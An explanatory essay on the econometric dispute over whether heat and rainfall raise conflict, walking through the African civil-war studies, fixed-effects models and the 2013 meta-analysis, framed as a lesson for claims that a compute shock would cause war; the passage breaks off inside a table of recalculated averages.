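# The climate–conflict dispute and what it teaches about claims that a compute shock would cause war

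## What is the dispute about, and what does a reader need to know to follow it?

The climate–conflict dispute, mostly among economists and political scientists, is over whether hot, dry or unusually wet periods raise the rate of violence. Hsiang, Burke and Miguel (2013), in *Quantifying the Influence of Climate on Human Conflict*, gathered 60 quantitative studies and reported "strong causal evidence" of a link in every major region of the world. Their median estimate was that violence between groups rises by 14 per cent, and violence between individuals by 4 per cent, for each standard deviation (roughly, a typical year-to-year swing for that place) towards heat or extreme rainfall. In 2014 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, reviewed many of the same studies. But its *Human Security* chapter found no "strong positive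 relationship" between warming and armed conflict in the research as a whole. Some studies on short-term warming had found a weak relationship and others none.

The two positions are somewhat closer than those sentences suggest. The IPCC chapter also called it a "justifiable common concern" that climate change raises the risk of armed conflict in certain circumstances. SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, pointed out that another chapter of the same IPCC report reached a different conclusion from fewer references. Hsiang and colleagues denied that climate is the sole or even the primary cause of conflict.

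They also measured different things. Hsiang and colleagues counted everything from assault to civil war, while the IPCC chapter covered only armed conflicts with more than 25 battle deaths in a year. Someone could accept that heat raises the assault rate and still doubt that it starts wars. But this difference doesn't resolve the disagreement, because Hsiang and colleagues' 2013 estimate was larger for conflict between groups than for violence between individuals.

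### The scarcity argument

The idea that shortage can lead to violence is older than the statistical studies that test it. Homer-Dixon (1994), in *Environmental Scarcities and Violent Conflict*, described three ways this could happen. States might fight each other for a shrinking supply of water or farmland. People who leave exhausted land might clash with the people already living where they settle. And hardship, together with weakened institutions, might lead to rebellion. He used "scarcity" to include shortages caused by population growth and unequal distribution as well as by falling supply.

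His team of thirty researchers then traced these routes through cases such as the Senegal River valley and the Philippines. They found plenty of violence inside countries and little support for the first route, war between states over renewable resources. States had fought over oil and minerals more often. Homer-Dixon suggested this was because oil and minerals can be turned into military power more directly than forests or fields can, and because the countries that depend most on land and water tend to be too poor to attack other countries.

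Homer-Dixon chose cases that already seemed to show a link between scarcity and violence. Such cases are useful for learning how scarcity leads to violence, but they can't show how often scarcity occurs without violence. To learn that, researchers need large-N studies, which are statistical studies of many cases, such as every African country in every year of two decades. Most of the dispute since 2004 concerns these studies.

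According to the scarcity argument, a group that depends on an input such as water or farmland will fight because the supply of that input falls. The claim that a compute shock would lead states to war has the same form, with chips as the input. A compute shock is a sudden, large fall in a state's access to the chips and data centres that train and run AI systems.

Both versions also require that the losing side have no better response than force. Homer-Dixon listed other responses: a society can use less, find a substitute, or make something else and trade it for what it lacks. Koubi (2025), in *The Impact of Climate Change on Conflict*, reports a related criticism, that the argument assumes people are powerless to adapt or negotiate. She also cites research in which cattle raids in dry parts of Africa became more frequent when rain was plentiful and the herds were worth more. Whether scarcity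 leads to violence is therefore an empirical question. Even knowing whether the effect exists and how large it is would not settle whether it carries over to a different resource and a different kind of conflict.

### What counts as conflict

"Conflict" in this literature can mean a punch or an invasion. The main categories are these:

| Outcome | Who is involved | Usual threshold |
|---|---|---|
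| Crime and other interpersonal violence | Individuals | None |
| Riots and communal violence | Groups, sometimes loosely organised | Varies; 25 battle deaths a year for "non-state conflict" |
| Civil conflict | A government and an organised group inside the country | 25 battle deaths a year; 1,000 for civil war |
| Militarized interstate dispute | One state threatens, displays or uses force against another | No deaths required |
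| Interstate war | The armed forces of two or more states | 1,000 battle deaths |

Intergroup conflict covers violence between groups, from riots to civil war. Some writers, including Koubi, also use the term for war between states. Militarized interstate disputes usually stop short of war. The Anglo-Icelandic Cod War of 1972–73 illustrates the type. It was a quarrel over fishing that Homer-Dixon thought too mild to call a resource war.

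The thresholds come from a few large data projects. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) records an armed conflict when fighting over government or territory, with a government on at least one side, kills at least 25 people in a calendar year. If it kills at least 1,000 in that year, the conflict counts as a war. Correlates of War, an older project, also requires 1,000 battle deaths within twelve months for a war, and uses "inter-state war" only for fighting between recognised members of the state system. UCDP classifies a conflict as interstate only if governments were the original parties on both sides, so a civil war does not become interstate when foreign troops join it.

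According to its 2026 codebook, UCDP applies the 25-death test to each pair of opponents separately. If two rebel groups each fight the government and each fight kills 20 people, UCDP records no conflict, although 40 people have died. It would record a conflict if the government fought one rebel group and 25 people died. For conflicts involving a government, UCDP lists the "location" as the state being challenged, even if the fighting happens elsewhere. This can mislead anyone who wants to match violence to weather. UCDP gives the example of the conflict between the United States and al-Qaeda, which took place mostly in Pakistan and Afghanistan.

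Researchers must also choose whether to measure onset, which counts the start of a conflict, or incidence, which counts every year in which it is under way. A civil war that runs from 1991 to 2000 gives one onset and ten years of incidence. The choice matters because a drought may prolong a war it did not start, and an incidence study will count this as an effect of the drought while an onset study will not. A war that drops below 25 deaths for a year and then flares up again is hard to classify under either measure, and researchers must choose a rule for whether the flare-up counts as a second onset.

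### The standard model

For modern data, Hsiang and colleagues drew their conclusions only from studies that use the following equation or a close variant, re-running some older data to fit it:

$$\text{conflict}_{it} = \beta \times \text{climate}_{it} + \mu_i + \theta_t + \varepsilon_{it}$$

The subscript *i* stands for a place and *t* for a period, usually a year.

- **conflict** is the outcome in that place and year. It might be a count of riots, or simply 1 if a civil conflict is under way and 0 if not.
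- **climate** is the temperature, rainfall or drought index for the same place and year.
- **β** is the number everyone is after: the change in conflict when the climate variable rises by one unit.
- **μ**, the place constant, is a single number for each place that stays the same in every year. It covers whatever does not change there over the period, such as terrain, colonial history and average climate.
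- **θ**, the year constant, is a single number for each year that is the same in every place. It covers events that hit everyone at once, such as a world recession.
- **ε**, the error, is everything else that happened in that place in that year.

Economists call the two constants fixed effects. An invented example with two countries and three years shows what they do.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Average |
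|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot country, temperature | 30 °C | 30 °C | 30 °C | 30 °C |
| Hot country, riots | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Mild country, temperature | 15 °C | 17 °C | 16 °C | 16 °C |
| Mild country, riots | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The averages alone can't show that heat causes riots. The hot country is 14 degrees warmer and has eight more riots a year, but it may also have a worse government, a bloodier history or other troubles. Hsiang and colleagues make the same point with Norway and Nigeria, which differ in more than climate. In the model, the hot country's constant accounts for its ten riots a year, so raising the ten to fifty in every year would not change β.

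The mild country does supply evidence. It had one more riot than usual in the year it was one degree warmer than its own average, and one fewer in the year it was one degree cooler. β is therefore one riot per degree, estimated entirely by comparing the country with itself.

Suppose that grain prices jump worldwide in year 2 and cause two more riots in each country. The hot country then has 12 riots and the mild country has five. With place constants alone, the model would also attribute the grain riots to heat, and β would double to two. The year constant corrects this. The hot country had two extra riots with no extra heat, so the model subtracts two from each country's count for year 2, and β goes back to one.

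But if a whole continent is hot in the same year, the year constant removes the shared heat along with the grain prices, leaving only the differences between places to learn from. Some studies instead use a smooth trend, either one for all places or a separate one for each. A trend keeps the shared hot years in the analysis, but a straight line would not account for a one-year price jump like the one above.

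The equation is also linear, but Hsiang and colleagues thought that temperature and rainfall probably both have curved relationships with conflict, at least in some settings. Some studies therefore measure how far rainfall is from normal in either direction, so that flood years and drought years both count as extreme.

### Why researchers treat yearly weather as nearly random

Fixed effects control for whatever is constant in a place or common to all places in a given year. They can't control for things that change in one country at a time, as most suspected causes of war do. Income is the standard example. A fall in income may lead to war, but war also lowers income, so finding the two together doesn't show which caused the other.

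Weather avoids this problem because neither rebels nor governments decide when a drought or heatwave happens. Whether a given year is hotter than normal for a particular place is close to random. Researchers therefore call weather a natural experiment, meaning that chance assigns a treatment they couldn't assign in a laboratory. They can then compare the same population in its hot years, when it is the treatment group, with its normal years, when it is the control group.

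Treating yearly weather as a lottery has limits, though. Hot years in much of the tropics also tend to be dry, so a study that includes only temperature may be measuring the effect of drought. Hsiang and colleagues conceded that few studies had separated the two. These studies also look at single years of weather, whereas climate change takes decades. *Does climate change cause conflict* (2025), from the International Growth Centre, an economics research organisation, calls it a big leap to assume that people respond to decades of change as they do to a single year's weather. They might adapt, or repeated shocks might wear them down.

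Even when the weather is random, estimates of β can be imprecise, because wars are rare. Hsiang and colleagues therefore ask whether a study that finds "no significant effect" can also rule out a large one. If its margin of error includes both zero and a large effect, the study is weak evidence either way. This test is fair, and critics can also apply it to studies that report a large effect with an equally wide margin.

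### The 1σ effect

One study measures heat in degrees and counts riots, and another measures drought on an index and counts years of civil war. To compare them, Hsiang and colleagues convert every result into a 1σ effect, which is the percentage change in conflict, relative to its average level, when the climate variable moves by one standard deviation (σ) in that place's own record. In the mild country above, σ is 1 °C, so if a change of 1 °C adds one riot to an average of two, the 1σ effect is 50 per cent, which would be very large in real data. Hsiang and colleagues call anything above 10 per cent important and admit that the cut-off is arbitrary.

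Because σ is the standard deviation of each place's own temperature, a small warming amounts to many σ where the temperature hardly varies from year to year. This is why Hsiang and colleagues expected almost every inhabited place to warm by more than 2σ by 2050, and some tropical regions by more than 4σ. Koubi gives their 14 per cent as the effect of one degree Celsius, but it is the effect of one σ, which can be much less or much more than a degree.

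The percentage is also relative to the base rate, which is how often the event happens anyway. If a country's risk of civil conflict is 1 in 100 in a normal year, a 14 per cent rise takes it to 1.14 in 100. The United States averaged more than two million violent crimes a year between 1979 and 2009, so a 1 per cent rise would mean more than 20,000 extra violent crimes a year.

### The main exchanges

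- **2004:** Miguel, Satyanath and Sergenti
- **2009–2010:** Burke, Miguel, Satyanath, Dykema and Lobell; Sutton and colleagues; Buhaug
- **2013–2014:** Hsiang and colleagues; the IPCC; Buhaug and colleagues
- **2019:** Koubi
- **2024–2025:** Burke, Ferguson, Hsiang and Miguel; Koubi; the IGC

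## Why did the same African data give opposite answers?

In two disputes about civil wars in sub-Saharan Africa, researchers started from much the same records and reached opposite conclusions. The rainfall dispute was mostly over how to measure a bad year, while the temperature dispute was over nearly every choice in the model.

### Rainfall

Miguel, Satyanath and Sergenti (2004), in *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, asked whether a bad economy leads to civil war. They used changes in rainfall to identify swings in growth that war couldn't have caused. This made sense in Africa, where the median country irrigated only 1 per cent of its cropland. They thought the method unsuitable for other regions, where they found no reliable link between rainfall and income.

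Their data covered 41 countries from 1981 to 1999. A civil conflict with at least 25 battle deaths was under way in 27 per cent of the country-years. They measured rainfall shocks as the percentage change from the year before, and found that a 10 per cent fall raised the risk of conflict in the following year by about 1.2 percentage points. They also estimated that a five-point drop in economic growth raised the next year's risk by more than 12 points, an increase of nearly half. They tested whether *future* rainfall was related to present conflict, which would have suggested a problem with the model, and found that it was not.

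Ciccone (2011), in a comment also titled *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, objected to the use of percentage changes. Rainfall returns quickly to its normal level. In these data, only about a sixth of one year's departure from normal carries over into the next. The percentage change therefore depends as much on last year's rain as on this year's. Suppose that two countries normally get 1,000 mm a year:

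| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Change in year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet year, then a normal one | 1,000 mm | 1,300 mm | 1,000 mm | −23% |
| Normal year, then a drought | 1,000 mm | 1,000 mm | 770 mm | −23% |

Miguel and colleagues' estimate implies that the risk of conflict in year 4 is about 2.8 points higher in both countries. But the first country had a wet year followed by a normal one, not a drought.

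Ciccone compared two models to separate the two cases. In both, *r* is rainfall, *t* is the year, and a difference in logs is roughly a percentage change. The models also include a constant and a trend for each country.

$$\text{Growth model: } \text{conflict}_t = a(\log r_t - \log r_{t-1}) + b(\log r_{t-1} - \log r_{t-2})$$

$$\text{Level model: } \text{conflict}_t = \beta_0 \log r_t + \beta_1 \log r_{t-1} + \beta_2 \log r_{t-2}$$

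If last year's drought causes conflict, β₁ should be negative. Ciccone ran the level model on Miguel and colleagues' data, with the outbreak of conflict as the outcome, and estimated β₁ at −0.026, with a standard error of 0.069. The true value probably lies within about two standard errors of an estimate, so this estimate is indistinguishable from zero. He estimated β₂ at 0.156, with a standard error of 0.068, which means conflicts were more likely to break out two years after a *wet* year.

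He also worked out what the growth model would report if the level model were true and each year's rain were independent of the last:

$$b = \frac{\beta_0 + \beta_1 - 2\beta_2}{3}$$

His estimate of β₀ was −0.073, so the formula gives b ≈ −0.14, compared with −0.12 from the growth model itself. About three-quarters of the −0.14 comes from β₂, the wet year two years back, and very little comes from last year's drought.

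This explains well how the 2004 result could arise without drought causing conflict. But Ciccone went too far when he wrote that the data "reject" the hypothesis of a negative β₁. His margin of error for β₁ runs from about −0.16 to +0.11, which includes the −0.12 that the growth model implies. When he counted every year of conflict instead of outbreaks, β₁ was −0.10, again with a wide margin. The data are too sparse to show which of the two years matters.

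### The reply on rainfall

In an early response, *Understanding Transitory Rainfall Shocks, Economic Growth and Civil Conflict*, Miguel and Satyanath (2010) accused Ciccone of relying on incorrect code and outdated conflict data in his draft. Ciccone attributed part of the discrepancy to 41 observations that they had dropped and he had kept.

The published reply, *Re-examining Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict* (Miguel and Satyanath, 2011), was more useful. It replaced rainfall changes with rainfall levels, as Ciccone wanted, and still found that low economic growth led to conflict. Each one-point drop in growth raised the risk of conflict by 1.9 percentage points, down from about 2.6, and the new estimate was at the edge of statistical significance.

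Ciccone (2011), in *Estimating the Effect of Transitory Economic Shocks on Civil Conflict*, answered that economic growth has the same problem as rainfall growth. Extra rain raises income that year, but the gain is gone two years later, so low growth may only mean that income is returning to normal after a good harvest. When he compared income with each country's own trend, he found no evidence that bad years raised the risk of conflict. Even this result depends on the details of the model, because Miguel and colleagues had reported, in a footnote to their 2004 paper, a model of income levels in which low income did go with more large wars.

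Miguel and Satyanath also argued that people may react to losses more than to absolute hardship. A farmer used to 1,300 mm of rain may be angry about 1,000 mm. They pointed out that their estimates for the two previous years, −0.115 and +0.110, were nearly equal and opposite, as the growth model requires. Ciccone replied that the risk rose only when a normal year followed a wet one, not when a dry year followed a normal one. If people react to losses, both should raise the risk. This is a good reply, but it depends on the same imprecise estimates.

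Ciccone also found no robust link between rainfall and civil conflict in newer data running to 2009, whether he used changes in rainfall or levels. Miguel and Satyanath replied that rainfall no longer tracked economic growth after 1999, so the newer data couldn't be used to test whether economic shocks cause conflict. That is a fair defence of their claim about the economy, but it doesn't support a claim that drought causes conflict.

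They also blamed revisions to the data. The new conflict series correlated at only 0.85 with the one they had used in 2004, and the new rainfall series at 0.89. They thought such revisions mattered more than the choice between changes and levels. If they are right, a result can disappear because someone recoded the conflicts, even if the model stays the same.

Ciccone has the better case that the 2004 rainfall result is not good evidence that droughts cause civil wars. Miguel and Satyanath can still argue that economic shocks cause conflict, since they cite other kinds of evidence, such as land invasions in Brazil and rebel recruitment in Burundi. They were less convincing when they wrote that they had yet to encounter a local study linking better rainfall with more conflict. A year earlier, in a paper with Burke, they had cited a study of livestock raids in northern Kenya as consistent with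 that link.

Both sides recommended finer data. *Identifying the impact of rainfall variability on conflicts at the monthly level* (2022) used monthly data and found that a shortage of rain didn't raise the risk of conflict but heavy rain lowered it, perhaps because flooded roads make fighting difficult. If so, wet periods could be more peaceful for reasons unrelated to income.

Ciccone's objection applies only to shocks that fade. World commodity prices tend to stay where a shock leaves them, so he considered the change from last year a sound measure for prices.

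### Temperature

Miguel and Satyanath had meanwhile joined Burke and other colleagues in a study of heat, *Warming increases the risk of civil war in Africa* (2009), which covered sub-Saharan Africa from 1981 to 2002. They counted a country as having a civil war in a given year if the war killed at least 1,000 people in battle that year. They found that one extra degree Celsius raised the risk of civil war by 4.3 percentage points. Using this estimate and climate projections, they forecast a rise of roughly 54 per cent in the incidence of armed conflict by 2030.

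The standard error on the 4.3 points was 2.2, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to almost nine points. That range is too wide to make the estimate a reliable basis for a forecast.

The 2009 model also included rainfall levels, which showed no clear effect. Buhaug, Hegre and Strand (2010), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Climate Variability and Civil War*, noted that this result undermined the earlier rainfall finding. Two of the researchers behind the 2009 model had also worked on that earlier study.

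In 2010, Sutton and colleagues objected that the link between temperature and war might be a coincidence, because both had been rising. They also objected that small changes to the model altered the temperature result too much. Satyanath, Burke and colleagues (2010), in *Reply to Sutton et al*, dismissed both objections as misunderstandings of the analysis.

A broader challenge came from Buhaug (2010), in *Climate Not to Blame for African Civil Wars*. He made several changes to the 2009 analysis:

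- He dropped the fixed effects, the constants that make the model compare each country only with itself.
- He added other controls, including each country's income in the previous year.
- He counted conflicts with as few as 25 battle deaths, and also looked at when wars began.
- He used a different rainfall dataset.
- He questioned the choice of years.

Buhaug concluded that climate variability was "a poor predictor of armed conflict". He thought the exclusion of ethnic groups from power, poor economies and the collapse of the Cold War system were better explanations. Buhaug, Hegre and Strand reported that the temperature finding did not hold under changes to the model or with other measures of climate and war.

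The original team responded with a short letter, Burke, Miguel and colleagues (2010), in *Climate robustly linked to African civil war*, and a longer paper, Burke, Dykema and colleagues (2010), in *Climate and Civil War*. In the longer paper they kept their fixed effects and varied the other choices, mostly one at a time. These are their estimates of the effect of one extra degree in the same year:

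| Version | Change in risk (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 1981–2002 | 4.3 | 2.2 |
| Newer conflict data and three more countries | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| Buhaug's climate data, original conflict data | 6.3 | 2.8 |
| Buhaug's climate data, newer conflict data | 7.3 | 3.2 |
| University of Delaware climate data, to 2002 | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| First year of a large war | 3.4 | 1.8 |
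| All conflicts with at least 25 deaths | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| First year of any such conflict | 0.7 | 2.6 |
| University of Delaware climate data, 2003–2008 | −1.2 | 1.9 |

The effect is fairly steady in the first six rows and disappears in the last three. Whether it is robust depends on which of these changes should matter.

Hsiang and Meng (2014), in *Reconciling disagreement over climate–conflict results in Africa*, sided with Burke. They argued that Buhaug had used the wrong statistical tests, or none, when he compared his results with Burke's. With the correct tests, they found nothing in his paper that rejected the 2009 result.

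The table shows why such tests matter. The estimate is 3.5 points for large wars, which is just significant at the loosest conventional level, and 1.4 points for all conflicts together, which isn't significant. The data are still compatible with the two effects being equal, because the estimates differ by 2.1 points, less than the standard error of the second alone. The difference in significance therefore doesn't show that heat affects large wars but not conflicts as a whole.

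However, even if Buhaug's estimates are too imprecise to overturn the 2009 result, that doesn't make the 2009 result more precise. Buhaug replied to Hsiang and Meng in 2014, as did a group led by the geographer John O'Loughlin, who argued that the choice of model and data affects the conclusions.

### Fixed effects

Burke's team is right to include country fixed effects. Hotter African countries also tend to be poorer and less democratic, and without fixed effects these differences distort the estimate for heat, a problem economists call omitted variable bias. In their letter, Burke and his co-authors complained that Buhaug had in effect tested whether their result survived adding more bias.

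Most quantitative research on civil war left out this combination of country constants and time trends, and that is the defence of Buhaug's choice to do the same. If the omission always invalidates the results, much of that research is worthless. That conclusion may be uncomfortable, but it isn't a reason to think the simpler model is unbiased.

Some of the disagreement arises because Buhaug and Burke's team asked different questions. Buhaug asked what predicts civil wars. An African country's politics and economy are a better guide than its temperature to whether it will have a war next year. Burke's team asked whether a given country is at greater risk in its hotter years. Climate could have a real effect on that risk and still be a poor predictor of civil war.

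### Controlling for income

Buhaug's income control raises the problem of the bad control, which is a control variable that the studied cause itself changes. Suppose heat leads to war in this way:

> hot year → poor harvest → lower income → war

A model that controls for income compares hot and normal years in which income was the same. But heat led to conflict by lowering income, so the comparison removes the effect the researcher is looking for.

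Suppose the risk of war is 15 per cent in any year when income falls and 5 per cent in any other year. Suppose also that heat affects this risk only by making a fall in income more likely.

| | Years in which income falls | Risk of war if income falls | Risk of war if it doesn't | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot years | 60 in 100 | 15% | 5% | 11% |
| Normal years | 20 in 100 | 15% | 5% | 7% |

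Heat raises the risk of war by four points. But when the researcher compares years with the same income, the risk is the same in hot and normal years, so heat seems to have no effect.

Burke and colleagues made this argument against Buhaug, and in general they are right. It has less force here because he controlled for the *previous* year's income, which this year's heat can't lower. The control could hide a delayed effect of last year's heat, but most of the effect in the 2009 model came in the same year as the heat.

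They had a second objection, which does apply. People who expect a war may stop investing before it starts:

> expected war → less investment → lower income

Last year's income may then already reflect this year's war, and including income can distort every other estimate in the model. So Burke's team still has the better case on income, but more because of this distortion than because of the bad-control argument.

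### Time trends

Temperature and large wars both generally rose in Africa during the period Burke's team studied. Sutton and colleagues worried that the two might be correlated simply because both were rising. To address this, the 2009 model gave each country its own straight-line trend and used only departures from it. In 2010 Burke's team tried four versions, combining separate or shared trends with straight or curved ones. The estimated effect of a one-degree rise stayed between 3.5 and 3.7 points.

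That answers the concern about the shape of the trend, but it doesn't account for sudden events that hit the whole continent, such as the end of the Cold War, which Buhaug considered one of the main causes of these wars. Accounting for those events would take a separate constant for each year, which none of the four versions had. Ciccone did run such a check for rainfall. Burke's team therefore answered Sutton's objection about trends as they described it, but not a stronger version of it.

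### Large wars and small ones

Buhaug considered the 1,000-death threshold unorthodox. Burke and colleagues replied that it had long been standard in Correlates of War, and that the most destructive wars matter most to policymakers.

Both points are reasonable, but the choice of threshold looks less principled next to the 2004 paper, where Miguel and colleagues called the same 1,000-death threshold "arbitrary" and warned that it could exclude conflicts that were major for small African countries. They used a threshold of 25 deaths for their main results. By 2010 Miguel and Satyanath had co-written a paper that treated small conflicts as "a somewhat different question".

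The results for small conflicts also only weakly challenge the original finding. The estimate for all conflicts is 1.4 points with a standard error of 3.7, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −6 to +9, which includes both zero and an effect twice as large as the original. By the test Hsiang and colleagues proposed for null results, this is weak evidence either way.

In the same analysis, Burke's team also found that wetter years had more conflict when they counted all conflicts with at least 25 deaths, a result significant at the 90 per cent level. In 2004, Miguel and colleagues had used the same threshold for much of the same period and concluded that rain made conflict less likely. The later model used rainfall levels, while the earlier one used changes in rainfall. This repeats the disagreement with Ciccone, but between two papers that share authors.

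The 2009 finding concerns large wars, and Burke's team should describe it that way, as Buhaug argues. But the team is right that a vague result for small conflicts doesn't refute the finding.

### When a war begins

Burke's team measured incidence, and critics asked whether heat also predicts onset. The answer depends on what counts as the start of a war. If a rebellion kills 200 people in 1990 and 1,500 in 1993, Burke and colleagues' measure of onset dates the large war to 1993, when deaths first passed 1,000. Buhaug's preferred measure dates it to 1990, when the fighting began.

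Burke and colleagues found an effect of 3.4 points on their own measure, almost the same as for incidence. They defended the measure by arguing that people give up less by joining a rebellion when harvests are poor, so the years that matter are those in which small wars become large ones. That theory is sensible, but it is about escalation. Their estimate for the start of any conflict with at least 25 deaths was only 0.7 points, with a standard error of 2.6.

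So Buhaug has the better case on whether heat starts wars, but the evidence from Burke's team fits better with the idea that heat makes existing fighting deadlier.

### Climate data and the choice of years

Burke's team won the argument over climate data. When they put Buhaug's preferred data into their own model, the estimated effect of one degree of warming grew from 4.3 percentage points to 6.3, and to 7.3 with the newer conflict data. A separate dataset from the University of Delaware gave 4.2.

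The choice of years is a harder problem for Burke and colleagues. *The Effects of Temperature on Political Violence* (2015) summarises Buhaug's complaint that Africa had both warming and war during the two decades in the original study, but after 2000 it kept warming while conflict became less common. Burke and colleagues extended their data and found no significant relationship between climate and large wars from 2003 to 2008. They conceded this in both the letter and the longer paper, and also conceded that the link was weaker for small conflicts. In a footnote, they added that country data seemed to show little effect of climate on civil wars outside Africa.

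They argued that adding years "answers a slightly different question", namely whether Africa was still as sensitive to climate as before. This is a sound defence of a historical finding, since what happened in 2005 can't change what happened in 1985. But the 2009 paper also contained a forecast for 2030, which assumed that the old relationship would continue. The first six years after the sample ended directly tested that assumption, and the relationship did not hold.

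### Robustness tests and different questions

A robustness test changes something that shouldn't matter if the claim is true, such as the choice between two good temperature records. If the result disappears, the claim is doubtful. Changing the threshold from 1,000 deaths to 25, or moving from Africa to Asia, tests how widely the claim applies. If the result disappears then, the original claim may still be true, but it covers less than people thought.

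Buhaug presented small conflicts as a test that the finding had failed, while Burke's team reclassified them as a separate matter. Whether they are a fair test should depend on how the claim is worded. "Hot years raised the risk of large civil wars in sub-Saharan Africa between 1981 and 2002" is consistent with nearly everything in the table, though with a wide margin of error. "Warming increases the risk of civil war in Africa", the title of the 2009 paper, has no date and no death threshold, so small conflicts and later years are fair tests of it.

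### Why an effect might fade

Burke and colleagues suggested that Africa itself had changed. Income per head grew by an average of 0.5 per cent a year in 1981–2002 and 2.8 per cent a year in 2003–2008, and political institutions became more democratic. They also mentioned that international peacekeeping had expanded, but admitted that the reasons remained unclear.

This explanation is in some tension with the 2004 paper, in which Miguel and colleagues found that economic shocks were just as likely to cause conflict in richer and more democratic African countries as in poorer and less democratic ones. If so, it isn't obvious why a few years of growth and democracy should have protected the continent. Miguel and Satyanath later found that rainfall stopped tracking economic growth after 1999, possibly because the growth was coming from outside farming. This could resolve the tension, since people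 might be as ready as ever to fight when incomes collapse, even if the weather no longer causes the collapse.

The effect may have faded partly because there were very few large wars after 2002 and the table measures effects in percentage points. If a hot year raises the risk of war by half, it adds five points when the usual risk is 10 per cent and only two when the usual risk is 4 per cent. The margin of error for 2003–2008 runs from about −5 to +2.5 points, which rules out an effect as large as the earlier estimate of 4.2 but not one of two points.

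Or the original effect may have been partly luck. Its margin of error extended down to zero, and estimates that barely pass a significance test tend to shrink when new data arrive.

If growth and better government weakened the effect, it could return when they falter. Burke and colleagues thought it equally possible that the coming decades would look like the 1980s and 1990s. If the effect was mostly luck, it should stay weak even when growth and government falter. Six years of data with very few large wars aren't enough to show which explanation is right.

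## What do the studies show when they are pooled?

The African studies disagreed partly because each contained too few wars to produce a precise estimate. A meta-analysis combines the estimates of many studies into an average and a spread. It can be more precise than any single study because errors in separate studies partly cancel out. But the analyst must decide how much weight to give each study and whether they all measure the same thing.

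### How pooling works

The simplest method, precision weighting, assumes that there is one true effect and that every study estimates it with some error. Each study gets a weight equal to one divided by the square of its standard error:

$$\bar{b} = \frac{\sum w_j b_j}{\sum w_j}, \qquad w_j = \frac{1}{s_j^2}, \qquad \text{standard error of } \bar{b} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum w_j}}$$

Here *b* is a study's estimate and *s* is its standard error. A study with half the standard error of another counts four times as much. Take three invented studies:

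| Study | Estimated 1σ effect | Standard error | Share of the average, precision weighting | Share of the average, random effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 1 | 78% | 41% |
| B | 10% | 2 | 19% | 37% |
| C | 25% | 5 | 3% | 22% |

A simple average of the three estimates is 13 per cent. The precision-weighted average is 5.8 per cent, because study A gets most of the weight. The weighted average has a standard error of 0.9, which is smaller than study A's.

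But the estimates from studies A and C are 21 points apart, about four times the standard error of the difference. Chance would hardly ever produce such a gap, so the true effects probably differ, perhaps because one study was of riots in a rich country and the other was of civil war in a poor one.

The random-effects model allows for this. It treats each estimate as the sum of three parts:

$$b_j = \mu + u_j + e_j$$

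- **μ** is the average true effect across all settings.
- **u** is the amount by which the true effect in this study's setting differs from that average.
- **e** is the study's sampling error.

The standard deviation of *u* is called τ. The model estimates τ from how much more the results vary than their standard errors alone would produce. If there is no extra variation, τ is zero and the model reduces to precision weighting. Otherwise each study's weight becomes 1/(s² + τ²). Because τ is the same for every study, the weights become more equal. If τ is five points in the example, the average rises to 10.7 per cent and its standard error to 3.3.

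The model yields two different ranges:

$$\text{confidence interval: } \hat{\mu} \pm 1.96 \times SE \qquad \text{prediction interval: } \hat{\mu} \pm 1.96 \times \sqrt{\tau^2 + SE^2}$$

The confidence interval is the likely range for the average effect, and the prediction interval is the likely range for the true effect in a new setting. More studies narrow the confidence interval, but they can't make the prediction interval much narrower than 1.96τ on either side, because τ measures real differences in the effect between places.

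### The 2013 estimates

In 2013 Hsiang and colleagues pooled 60 studies. They included only experiments and studies that used the standard model or a close variant, and they excluded results with bad controls. The studies still covered subjects as different as retaliation between baseball players on hot days and the collapse of the Maya.

The pooled averages are based on fewer results than the figure of 60 suggests. They use only data from after 1950, because a civilisation that collapses once has no normal rate of collapse against which to measure a percentage change.

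| Outcome | Estimates pooled | Precision-weighted average per 1σ | Standard error | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intergroup conflict | 21 | 11.1% | 1.3 | 13.6% |
| Intergroup conflict, temperature measures only | 12 | 13.2% | 2.0 | not given |
| Interpersonal violence | 11 | 2.3% | 0.12 | 3.9% |

The widely quoted 14 and 4 per cent are the two medians. Hsiang and colleagues also stressed that the results agreed in direction. All 27 modern estimates for temperature, including El Niño and some drought indices, linked warmer conditions to more conflict. For rainfall, 17 of 19 estimates were in the expected direction, although the studies measured rainfall in several ways.

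They also ran a random-effects model. For intergroup conflict, the standard deviation between studies was 7.4 points, about two-thirds of the average effect. They concluded that the true effects "likely differ across settings" and called for more research into why. The results for interpersonal violence varied less, probably because most of those studies used very large samples from a single country, the United States.

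### Three objections

*One effect to rule them all?* (Buhaug and colleagues, 2014) argued that the 2013 average was stated too precisely, combined findings that were not comparable and left out too many weak results.

The precision objection is that precision weighting treats studies as independent even when their data overlap. A second study of the same wars adds less information than a study of different wars would. Nineteen of the 22 studies of modern intergroup conflict included African countries, and about half of those covered only sub-Saharan Africa after 1980. Buhaug and colleagues found a correlation of 0.61 between the errors of the 2009 temperature model and those of Buhaug's 2010 model.

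As an example of unlike things being averaged together, they cited the study with the most weight, which concerned rainfall and land invasions in Brazil. Most of those invasions were non-violent. The study had a 0.204 share of the total weight, compared with 0.021 for a study of drought and civil war across sub-Saharan Africa and 0.002 for one of riots in India. It was given the most weight because its data were precise, regardless of whether land invasions are a good guide to civil war.

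Rainfall raised a similar problem. One study found more riots in India when rainfall decreased from the year before. Another found somewhat more violence in Africa in very wet periods. Hsiang and colleagues marked these different measures of rainfall in different colours, but counted both results as evidence that abnormal rainfall raises conflict.

Buhaug and colleagues pointed out that the sample's only study of rainfall and civil conflict across countries was the 2004 paper by Miguel and colleagues. The sample left out Ciccone's critique and the 2009 finding by Burke's team that rainfall had no clear effect. When Buhaug and colleagues added 12 climate measures from studies already in the sample, all 12 estimates were below the 2013 average and none was statistically significant.

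They then recalculated the average with three changes, first separately and then together:

| Version | Median effect per 1σ | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Original sample | 11.0% | −2.7 to 27.3 |
| Civil conflict only | 9.7% | −5.9 to 30.5 |
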